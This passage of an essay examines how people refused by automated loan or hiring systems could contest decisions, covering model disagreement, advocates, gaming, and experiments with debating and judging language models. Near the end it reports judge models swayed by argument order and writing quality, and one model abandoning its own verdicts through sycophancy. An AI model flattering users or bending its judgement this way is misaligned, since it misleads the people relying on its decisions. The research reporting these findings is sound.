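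Many of the cases, such as a settlement over hidden fees at the delivery company Grubhub, also have little to do with a decision about one person. CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet counts as a success, although she won only a right to an explanation. The figures therefore only weakly support the idea that refused applicants would win more often with evidence. The four detailed explanations that produced no result are suggestive, but there are only four.

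Stewart's proposal is more useful than the statistics. It would give people the right to verify their data, compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, and test the system themselves. They would have 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access, and could then make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that decided their case. If the organisation had not kept that version, the presumption would be in the person's favour.

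Stewart imagines a 58-year-old engineer, Maria, whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This would entitle her to an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference, but it would not automatically get her the job. Because some systems score the same application slightly differently each time, Stewart would generally ignore shifts that neither change the outcome nor move someone by more than 15 percentile points.

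### Who pays?

Showing people their own data is easy because the lender already has it. Using rival models is also practical. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) found that a few hundred models can reveal most of the disagreement in a much larger set, provided that developers vary the training data as well as the settings. The lender could train these models once and use them for every applicant, although it would have to check each one for fairness too.

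The main expense is paying people to review the challenges. Stewart expects few of those with a right to test a decision to use it, because the 200 million Americans with active credit records file only about 8 million disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people. But most of those people have not just been refused something, so a lender should plan for a higher rate among refused applicants. By Stewart's figures, handling a credit dispute costs $5 to $10. Reading six years of bank statements and deciding what they prove would cost more.

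Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support contestation, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. This is persuasive for decisions about mortgages or disability benefits. For a €10 phone contract like CK's, a full review could cost more than the company would earn from the customer, and other customers would pay for it. A reasonable minimum for such a contract would be a list of the data used and a simple way to correct errors in it.

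### Can a layperson use this evidence?

The applicant knows what she owes, so she can spot a wrong debt figure without help. She can't train 100 rival models, but the lender can train them and report one number. Queries are harder to use, because she has to guess what to test. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows everything about his own life but not which part is causing the pain. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest a case worker could do the same for someone contesting a decision.

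Stewart concedes that American civil rights groups use trained testers, not individual home-seekers, to detect housing discrimination. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries could automatically check for common kinds of discrimination, and publicly funded services could help with the rest. Without that help, a right to query the model would mostly benefit people who are already good at dealing with institutions. This problem is much smaller for the right to see and correct one's data, so that right should come first.

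### Would nearly every borderline refusal be open to challenge?

Many refusals would be contestable if a different prediction from one other model were enough to contest them. Frohnapfel and colleagues examined more than two million decision trees of similar accuracy, built from data about criminal defendants. About 52% of the people in the data received a different prediction from at least one of the trees. With only 500 models, the figure was about 48%.

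The result also depends on what counts as similar. In a separate test on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one as similar. A lender could fairly say that such a model is worse than its own.

Models don't always disagree so often. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built many similarly accurate models and found that these agreed about individuals much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. This may be partly because all the models were simple points systems built under the same constraints.

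Where models do disagree, Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. A lender doing the same would use each applicant's highest score. Both our applicant and the person earning €25,000 would then get loans. This is generous, but it in effect lowers the cut-off for everyone the models disagree about, and some of those people will default. Giving people the benefit of the doubt is easier to defend when their freedom is at stake than when a lender's money is at stake.

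Reversing every disputed refusal would have the same effect. Borderline approvals are just as arbitrary as borderline refusals, but nobody contests the approvals. A better answer, from Frohnapfel and colleagues, is to measure how much the models disagree about each person. Their conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority, so it is 0.3 if 30 of 100 models approve the applicant and 0.5 if they split evenly. They recommend that a human review cases with a high ratio.

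A reviewer who sees only the same three numbers can't do much better than the models. She needs new information, and Freiesleben and colleagues consider overruling evidence particularly important when a prediction is uncertain. A high conflict ratio could therefore prompt the lender to ask for rent records before refusing an applicant. This also matters for fairness between groups, because research reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) finds that disagreement is greatest near the cut-off and affects minorities disproportionately.

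### Building a best-case statement from this evidence

A wrong value doesn't belong in a best-case statement. If the AI notices that the bank statements show the final payment on a loan that the credit bureau still lists, the lender should check this and correct the score before deciding.

Rival models and overruling evidence fit much better. The lender could write:

> We ran your application through 100 other models that predict repayment as accurately as ours, and 30 of them would have approved you. None of these models uses rent payments, and your bank statements show 72, all on time.

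The two pieces of evidence strengthen each other. The split between the models shows that her case is uncertain, and the rent record is a reason to resolve the uncertainty in her favour. A reviewer can check both. The applicant can also see that 70 models decided against her, so she is less likely to have false hope than if she saw only the rent argument.

If only the applicant has evidence that would overrule the decision, such as a letter from a previous lender confirming that she repaid a large loan early, she still has to provide it.

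## The case for a separate advocate, and the case for reasons alone

A lender that refuses an applicant and then writes the best argument for her has to speak for both sides. Some people think the applicant should instead make her own case, or have it made by a human representative or a second AI that works only for her. Others think nobody needs to make it, because the lender owes her only accurate reasons for the refusal.

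### The conflict of roles

Recourse is cooperative, since the lender and the applicant both gain if she pays down her debts and applies again, whereas contestation is adversarial. As Huang and Grote point out, an organisation that helps someone find its mistake may lose trust or face a legal claim, so it can have a motive to hide the mistake. That motive also gives the lender a reason to write a weak best-case statement.

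The lender could give the job to a fresh copy of its AI that has not seen the refusal. That copy wouldn't be defending a conclusion it had already reached, but the lender would still write its instructions and approve the letter. An advocate who answers to the applicant doesn't have this problem, and can also check the file with her for mistakes such as the repaid loan.

### A chance to respond before the decision is final

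The applicant herself is the cheapest advocate. Since January 2026, employers in Ontario with 25 or more staff have had to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants, but they don't have to do anything for a candidate whom the AI wrongly screens out. In Wilson's *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy, proposes that the AI explain why a candidate seems not to fit and that the candidate be able to answer before the rejection becomes final. The answer would count as evidence.

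A lender could do the same by writing, "We intend to refuse your application because your debts are 30% of your income. You have ten days to reply." If the applicant repaid a €2,400 loan last year, she could send the receipt, and the lender would raise her score to 10 and approve her.

The AI has to give its reasons before the person replies. Harvard D3 describes an experiment in which people assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years on a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation worth more to them, which they had not anticipated. An applicant, by contrast, knows why she was out of work, but without the lender's reasons she may not think to mention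 it.

Tsipursky's idea is harder to apply to jobs than to loans. Suppose 300 people apply for a post, the AI proposes to drop 280, and half of those reply. Someone at the company then has to read 140 replies, though the company bought the software to avoid reading 300 applications. If the AI reads them instead, the replies become a second round of the competition, and people who write well or have free time gain an advantage. Loan applicants don't usually compete for a single place, so one person's reply does little harm to the others.

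### Reviewers and caseworkers

A human reviewer can help if the reviewer has the power to act. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, which Kerry Thornhill sent to Hong Kong's banking regulator in November 2026, makes this point with a fictional applicant, Mei Lau. She earns HKD 24,000 a month in salary and HKD 6,000 from a services contract, and the loan requires an income of HKD 30,000.

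In one version of the story, the bank's AI mistakes the contract payments for transfers between Lau's own accounts. The refusal notice names the excluded payments, she explains what they are, and a reviewer checks her statements and withdraws that reason for the refusal. In the other version, the AI correctly excludes the payments under the bank's rule against counting contracts that can end with less than 90 days' notice, since hers needs only 30. Lau accepts this but asks why such a contract should count for nothing. The reviewer doesn't know and refuses to invent a reason. The refusal stands, and the bank records that her objection is still open.

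Our loan applicant's argument about rent belongs with the second version, because she also objects to a rule that the bank applied correctly. A reviewer who can only recheck the calculation can't help her, and neither can an advocate who can address only that reviewer. Thornhill's proposal would at least make the bank admit that it hasn't answered her argument, though no bank has tested the proposal.

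A reviewer employed by the bank is neutral at best. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people should have free experts and advocates of their own, and takes welfare caseworkers as a model. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign.

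An advocate who handles many cases can also notice patterns. If several people with bipolar disorder told her that employers kept rejecting them after personality tests, she could suspect discrimination long before any one of them could show it. A best-case statement drawn from one applicant's file can't reveal such a pattern.

### Special advocates in closed hearings

British courts already appoint advocates for people who can't see the evidence against them. In some national security cases, the government asks the court to consider secret material at a hearing that excludes the other party and their lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, attends in their place. Under the rules that the High Court summarised in *Al Libi v Home Office* (2026), the government can't rely on the secret material at a contested hearing unless a special advocate has been appointed. The advocate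 represents the excluded party's interests but is not responsible to that party and takes no instructions from them.

The advocate may talk to the party before seeing the secret material. After that, *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* bar the two from discussing the case without the court's permission, although the advocate can still talk to the government's side. This prevents leaks, but it also stops the advocate from asking the party whether a secret allegation has an innocent explanation.

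A lender could use a similar arrangement to protect its model. An independent expert would inspect the model in confidence and argue for the applicant without telling her how it works. To avoid the weakness of the closed hearings, the expert should still be free to ask her about the facts in her file, since her own data are not secret from her.

Special advocates are also slow to appoint and hard to find. In *Witness IIA126 v The Chairman of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), the claimant asked for documents in September 2025. The deadline for saying which requests to pursue slipped to February 2026 because appointing the special advocates had been "unavoidably lengthy". The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reports that 25 special advocates, 16 of them senior barristers, decided to take no new work.

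Their independence needs protection too. In January 2026, government lawyers entered the office of the special advocate in the *Al Libi* case and took documents from her safe. Some were legally privileged, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*. She had obtained the material in an earlier case and used it successfully in the new one. The judge held that the ordinary rules on disclosed documents also bind special advocates. But Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office* interprets his judgment as also showing that the seizure fundamentally undermined the special advocate system. An AI advocate running on the lender's computers would be far more exposed, because the lender could read its notes directly.

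### AI tools that draft appeals

In the United States, patients can already use AI to contest an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Fight Health Insurance, a tool launched in 2024, takes the insurer's denial letter and drafts an appeal for the patient to edit and send. Counterforce Health and Claimable offer similar services.

Patients use these tools on their own behalf and can give them information the insurer doesn't have. But the tools depend on the denial letter for the reasons they need to rebut. If a lender told an applicant only that her debts were too high, her AI could write a fluent appeal about her debts without discovering that the lender's formula ignores rent. A separate advocate therefore needs good reasons and access to the file at least as much as the applicant does.

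The tools also help only people who look for them. The health research group KFF found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed about 44% of the appealed denials. Those cases were probably stronger than average, but it would be surprising if none of the rest were strong. A best-case statement in the refusal letter would reach everyone who was denied, including people who don't know they can appeal.

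Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, shows how much it matters to have help. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised this as possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that enforces employment law. Vredenburgh thinks most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained.

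AI could narrow this gap, since a drafting tool costs much less than a lawyer. Vredenburgh would accept AI experts for answering questions about decisions that distribute benefits, and would reserve human help for people going through an appeal. The gap wouldn't close completely, because some people would have a better tool, or a relative who knows what to ask it. For everyone to have an advocate, the lender or the state has to assign one automatically and pay for it. An advocate paid by the lender may depend on the lender for future work, which brings back part of the conflict of roles.

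### Are humans held to this standard?

A human loan officer who turned someone down would normally give a sentence or two of reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that it is a double standard to demand much more from an AI. People often don't know why they made a decision, and they make up reasons afterwards. One researcher they quote thinks a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, though no refusal letter would give appearance as a reason.

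Zerilli and colleagues support some right to explanation. They want the kind of explanation people give each other, which usually picks out the most decisive of a few factors and briefly defends its importance. The loan applicant might be told, "We refused you mainly because your debts are 30% of your income, and borrowers with debts that high often fall behind." They think unnecessary detail makes a decision less transparent.

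The case for reasons alone is an objection to demands to inspect a model's inner workings. A best-case statement gives the kind of reason one person would give another, such as that an applicant pays rent on time, and doesn't describe those workings. Requiring one would still hold an AI to a higher standard than loan officers, but standards for humans vary, and we already expect more of judges.

Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Human minds are opaque in fairly stable ways that are similar from person to person, so we know roughly what to expect from a prejudiced loan officer. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they could discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is a good reason to examine opaque models more closely than people. It is a weaker reason for a best-case statement, which could be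 fair to the applicant and still reveal nothing about a hidden bias. The argument also barely applies to a fixed formula with three inputs.

### Judging the system by its results

Other critics doubt that people have a right even to reasons. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers someone who is refused a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The refusal may be fair if loan history matters as evidence that people use credit responsibly, but it is arguably much less fair if loan history matters only because richer people tend to have it. She needs the reason behind the rule to tell which is true, but a model doesn't have reasons as a person does, and the company may keep its own reasons secret.

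A full right to explanation would also open companies to much more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor accepts that such an overhaul could be justified, but thinks it would need a very strong case. Where a system is opaque, Taylor would judge it by its outcomes. If a lender's model consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, however the model works.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, likewise argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

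These arguments make a strong case for checking outcomes, which is the better way to find a bias against a whole group. But comparing groups is a bad way to find scattered errors. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, and 100 of them only because an old loan is still on their files. If the 100 are spread evenly across ages, sexes and incomes, a comparison between groups won't reveal the errors. The critics could answer that the 100 need only see their data, without any explanation of the model. That would be enough when the data is wrong, but it wouldn't help someone whose best argument is that the lender ignored her rent. Huang and Grote object more generally that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's own agency.

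Reasons alone are sometimes enough. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that sent people notices of welfare debts. It spread their yearly income evenly over the year, so it treated many seasonal workers as having earned money in weeks when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their own notices were wrong. They didn't need a detailed account of their own cases or someone to write an argument for them. It helped that the flaw was easy to understand and affected many people.

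### Gaming and real improvement

A common objection to telling people more about a decision is that they will use the information to cheat. The standard mathematical model of this problem comes from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In the model, a person with inputs x can change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′), and will do so if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the change costs.

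Suppose a loan is worth slightly over €300 to each applicant, and that hiding debt from the credit bureau costs €50 per percentage point. Anyone who knows the formula will hide up to 6 points of debt to qualify. Hiding all 6 adds 3 to their score, so people with a true score of 7 can reach the cut-off of 10. If the lender expects this, it can raise the cut-off to 13. It then lends to people with true scores of 10 or more, as it did before anybody cheated, but those between 10 and 13 have to hide debt to qualify, so an honest applicant with a true score of 11 is refused.

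Cheating is also easier for some people than for others. If an applicant's family can help her hide debt for €25 a point, she can add 6 to a true score of 7 and get the loan that the honest applicant didn't. Huang and Grote take this danger seriously because people who are already privileged tend to have more ways to manipulate a score, which could widen inequality over time.

Hardt's model assumes that changing the inputs never changes whether someone deserves the loan. That holds for hiding debt, but paying debt off leaves a borrower with more money for the next repayment. In 2019 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied people who can put effort into either cheating or real improvement, and worked out when a decider can choose a scoring rule that makes improvement the better option. Any disclosure should therefore be judged by whether the change it encourages would make people more likely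 to repay, or only make them look that way.

Vredenburgh proposes telling people what generally causes good outcomes, such as what helps borrowers repay, and not just which inputs raise a score. A university that builds a new gym because a ranking counts gyms may rise in the ranking without making its students better off. If it learned what improves students' welfare, it would have a reason to do that instead.

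A best-case statement does little to help applicants cheat. The rent argument relies on something the formula doesn't count, so another applicant can't use it to raise her score. Applicants might start sending rent records if the lender accepted them on appeal, but a genuine record of six years of punctual payments requires having made them. The lender would only have to watch for forged bank statements, as it already does for forged payslips.

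### Copying the model

Companies also worry that competitors will use explanations to copy their models. A competitor who could see exact scores could recover any formula with three weights and a constant from four well-chosen test applications. Counterfactuals can reveal almost as much, since three were enough to work out the loan formula's approval rule.

A best-case statement can reveal much less. The lender could write, "Your bank statements show 72 rent payments, all on time, and paying a fixed bill for six years is a sign that you will repay a loan," without revealing any of the formula's weights. The longer version of the rent argument included the facts that a year in a job earns two points and that the applicant was three points short. The lender could leave out both, though the applicant would then find it harder to judge how close she came.

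The protection has limits. A lender that always cites rent in applicants' favour will eventually reveal that its model ignores rent. EU law may also require it to disclose more than that, with a regulator or court deciding what counts as a trade secret. Still, a company worried about copying has more reason to resist counterfactuals than best-case statements.

### The cost of a longer letter

Some decisions don't need a longer letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough. In other cases, so little is at stake that even an explanation is unnecessary.

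A language model can draft the extra paragraph in a loan refusal for very little money, but somebody should check that it is accurate. At three minutes per letter, checking letters to 10,000 refused applicants takes 500 hours. Appeals cost more. If 4% of those applicants appeal and each review costs €50, the lender spends €20,000, or €2 per refusal. If the letters persuade 30% to appeal, the lender spends €15 per refusal.

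The lender's lawyers may also worry that an applicant will quote the statement against the company in court. She could make the same argument without the lender's help, but a judge might give it more weight if the lender had written it. A cautious lender would therefore make its statements vaguer, which is a good reason to let a separate advocate write them when a case is likely to end in court.

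Writing best-case statements only for near misses would reduce the time spent checking them. If 1,500 of the 10,000 applicants scored between 7 and 10, checking their letters would take 75 hours. An applicant who scored 2 is unlikely to have an argument worth eight points, but she may well have a wrong figure in her file. She should still receive the reasons and the data behind them, and have a chance to correct the data before the lender decides.

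## Whether arguing the other side makes the decision better

If writing the best case for each applicant led lenders to wrongly refuse fewer people, that alone could justify the staff time it takes. It matters when the lender's AI writes the case and who reads it. The AI can argue for the applicant before it decides, or decide first and then write the argument for the refusal letter. It can also set out both sides for a loan officer, who then decides.

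Evidence that arguing the other side changes decisions doesn't show that it improves them, because the decisions it changes may have been correct already. Suppose a lender is about to refuse 100 applicants, and 10 of those refusals are wrong. If considering the case for approval leads the lender to approve 20 of the 100 more or less at random, it will correct about 2 mistakes and make about 18 new ones.

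### Considering the opposite

The classic experiments on people are in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Lord and colleagues suspected that people misjudge evidence because they never ask whether the opposite of what they believe might be true. The two experiments involved 150 people. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty assessed new research on whether it deters murder. In the other, people tested an impression of somebody's personality, such as that the person was an extrovert.

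Some participants were told to consider the opposite. In the death penalty experiment, this meant asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Others received materials that made the opposite possibility easier to see, and a comparison group was told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair.

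A loan officer could ask herself the same question: "Would I have dismissed six years of rent payments if I had been inclined to approve?" Seeing the score of 7 may also pull her judgement towards refusal. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts were less swayed by a suggested figure after listing arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the figure and the counter-arguments added together, which suggests that the arguments offset the pull but don't remove it.

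Language models may respond to such instructions differently from people. *CogBias* (2026) found that instructions meant to remove bias raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on questions about framing, where the wording of a problem sways the answer, but lowered it by 13.4 points on questions about the halo effect, where one good or bad trait affects how everything else is judged. A lender that adds "consider the opposite" to its AI's instructions should therefore test the change on past cases before relying on it.

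### Real and role-played dissent

The officer may instead read a case for the applicant that the AI has written. The research on people is less encouraging when someone else makes the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people an experimenter had asked to disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first experiment. Participants sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. The lowest option was "$1 to $75,000" and the highest was more than $525,000. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the others were scripted. In one version, all the others agreed with the participant. In the other two, one member argued for a high award, using the same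 words in both versions. In one of these the member gave it as a sincere opinion, and in the other the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. The exercise seems to have made them surer of it.

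Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to improve on the devil's advocate. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant proposed solutions. The researchers tested one advocate whose own opinion nobody knew, one who openly believed the opposite of what she argued, and one who openly believed what she argued. A sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three advocates did. Even the advocate who believed her argument lost her effect once people knew she had been asked to make it.

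An argument that a lender has instructed its AI to write is clearly role-played dissent. An officer might rebut it in her head and refuse the applicant with more confidence than before. But Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions, and a pain-and-suffering award has no correct figure. The AI's paragraph may also contain facts the officer hasn't seen, such as the 72 rent payments, which would be new to her regardless of who pointed them out.

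Lenders can also get sincere dissent by letting the applicant reply before the decision is final, since she means what she says. Rival models that would approve her are another possible source because nobody instructed them to disagree. However, an officer might not see a model's output as a sincere opinion.

### Judge models and the skill of the advocate

A language model that reads both sides may pick whichever is better written. Suttle and Lillis tested this on 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose these cases because competent lawyers could defend either result.

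Four language models acted as advocates. For each side of each case, they wrote the strongest honest argument they could in up to 300 words, for a total of 1,200 arguments. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with more or less room to reason. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates. The advocates appeared on either side at random, so each would win about half the time if their skill didn't affect the judge.

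Suttle and Lillis measure how persuadable a judge is by how far each advocate's win rate is from one half. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n contests, the measure is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. For example, if one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, it is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure ranges from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro favoured the strongest advocate in about two-thirds of these contests, and one DeepSeek model did so in about nine-tenths.

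The order of the arguments also affected the verdict. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between the strongest and weakest advocates with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them. Three judges significantly favoured whichever side came first, and five favoured whichever came second. Random variation doesn't explain most of these reversals. With no arguments to read, one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, but reversing the order changed its verdict in 18% of contests.

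A judge that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable on average, but it also changed 58% of its verdicts when the order changed. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case. They agreed on only 100 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models in effect did. But GPT-4o's arguments persuaded the judge models least, and neither graduate ranked them last. The judge models were therefore responding to something the graduates didn't value.

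Part of an advocate's success came from legal substance. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. The number of arguments had no consistent effect. Four judges from the Qwen family favoured the side that made more arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

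Suttle and Lillis did not assess whether the arguments led to better decisions, which would be hard to do with split appeals. Their results show that a best-case statement can change a model's verdict, and that the change may depend on how well the statement is written. A lender that uses a strong model to justify refusals and a cheap one to argue for applicants would therefore bias the result towards refusal. It should use the same model for both sides and run each case with the two arguments in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, a human should decide.

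### Splitting one judge into several roles

A single model that judges a file has to find the facts, weigh them favourably, weigh them critically and reach a verdict, all in one pass. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that the favourable and critical readings then never really meet. Wahi had found AI judges of software too lenient, and proposes giving the four jobs to separate roles:

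- An examiner lists the facts and may not comment on quality.
- An advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
- A challenger argues for a lower one.
- An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the facts and decides.

If the adjudicator confirms a serious fault, a fixed rule caps the score, however well the advocate has argued. For example, software with a critical resource leak can't score above 2 out of 5 for robustness. A lender worried about harshness could use the reverse rule, where an application that narrowly fails always goes to a loan officer if a fact in the applicant's favour is confirmed.

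Wahi has not run the four-role judge, so its effect has not been measured. A much smaller change, making the judge write its reasons before its scores, brought a reliable gain, whereas six rounds of rewriting its scoring guide reached a plateau. That gain fits the idea that arguing for the applicant before reaching a verdict would help, though a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 software projects.

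Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separate roles in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave language models 300 factual claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. In their hearing, an advocate and a challenger submit quotations from the packet, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing who submitted it or which side it was meant to support. The program uses the remaining quotations to work out a verdict, or gives no verdict.

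| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
| --- | --- |
| One small judge (9 billion parameters) | 186 |
| One larger judge of the same family (27 billion) | 156 |
| The small judge asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 |
| The small judge, overruled whenever the hearing reached a verdict | 195 |
| The hearing alone | 153 to 164 |

The hearing improved on the small judge, but asking that judge five times worked just as well with similar resources. The hearing did worse on its own because it ended without a verdict on almost half the claims. Using it to overrule a judge also reversed four or five of every hundred verdicts the judge had got right.

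Other experiments with debating models give mixed results. *L-MAD* (2026) reports gains of up to 8% on legal reasoning over strong single models, though the best form of debate depended on the model. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), adding a judge to a debate helped less on legal tasks and with stronger models. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a debate system whose ratings of written answers matched human ratings 10–16% better than a single model's did. But many such comparisons give the debaters far more computing power than the single model. Earlier research reviewed by Pavlíček and colleagues found that most of the gain comes from taking a majority vote on the debaters' first answers, before any debate.

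Debate can also require much more computation. The seven-turn courtroom debate in *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) processes 11 to 14 times as much text as a single model reasoning step by step. That may be justified for a mortgage decision, but a lender should first check whether five readings of the file without debate would work as well.

The hearing's outcome depended on which model was the auditor and hardly at all on which models argued. That is a clear advantage over Suttle and Lillis's legal contests, where the judges often followed the better advocate. Checking facts is different from deciding contested law, but the format probably helped too, because the auditor weighed quotations without knowing which side they were meant to support. A lender could copy this by giving the deciding model "72 payments of €900, none late", with the page reference, and saving the persuasive paragraph for the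 letter.

### When a human reads both sides

In many organisations, an AI recommends a decision and a human makes it. The human may over-rely on the AI, which means accepting its recommendation when it is wrong. Reducing over-reliance doesn't always make decisions more accurate, because a warning that makes people reject bad advice can also make them reject good advice.

Two studies from 2023 showed people the other side. Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with a language model's help. People who read a wrong explanation tended to believe it. Reading one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this over-reliance, but did not make people significantly more accurate than those using search results. Reingold and colleagues showed people a second model's reasons for disagreeing with the first, which reduced over-reliance but left overall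 accuracy about the same.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found gains in both. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

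The researchers then added counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. Some participants saw them only when they had just rated their trust above 8. When trust was that high and a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%.

Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw them every time. When the AI was overconfident, participants with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they saw none. In another test on the science questions, a ten-second pause with no argument, given at moments of high trust, also reduced errors. Part of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from slowing people down.

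If a lender attaches the applicant's best case to every file, officers may stop reading it. The lender could instead show it only for applicants who narrowly missed approval, or only to officers who report very high trust in the system. Loan officers may need the help more than these participants did, because they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid, so their trust in the system could stay too high for years.

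Explaining the weaknesses in an AI's answer doesn't always help. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people chose whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or call for more research. Some read about the conflicts and agreements in the evidence that made the AI more or less certain. They used its wrong verdicts 32% of the time, compared with 36% for people who saw no explanation, which wasn't a significant difference. Nor did the explanations make people significantly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants relied most on the evidence itself, which was one click away, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. A loan officer may likewise gain more from a link to the bank statements than from a paragraph about them.

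Giving only the AI's side is riskier. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with explanations. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. By contrast, explanations helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers, and they also recovered from more of its mistakes. The first result is probably the better guide to lending, because a loan officer can't check a prediction about repayment the way a reader can check the logic of a test answer against the question.

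### Arguments written after the verdict

If the lender's AI writes the applicant's best case only after refusing her, the case can't have improved that decision. It can improve the outcome only if something reopens the decision, such as an appeal or a second look by the AI.

A second look by the same model can go badly wrong. In another of their experiments, Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide each appeal from the facts alone, then gave them an argument for the opposite result. In one version, the model saw its own earlier decision along with the argument. In the other, it saw the argument but not the decision. These are the shares of verdicts that changed:

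| Judge | Earlier decision shown | Earlier decision not shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (less reasoning) | 6% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (more reasoning) | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 69% | 93% |

Seeing its earlier decision made GPT-5.1 more likely to stick to it, but made Claude far more likely to abandon it. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Newer models may behave differently, but a lender can't assume that its model will judge an appeal independently of the first decision. With Qwen, almost any applicant with a well-written argument might win an appeal, whether or not she deserved to.

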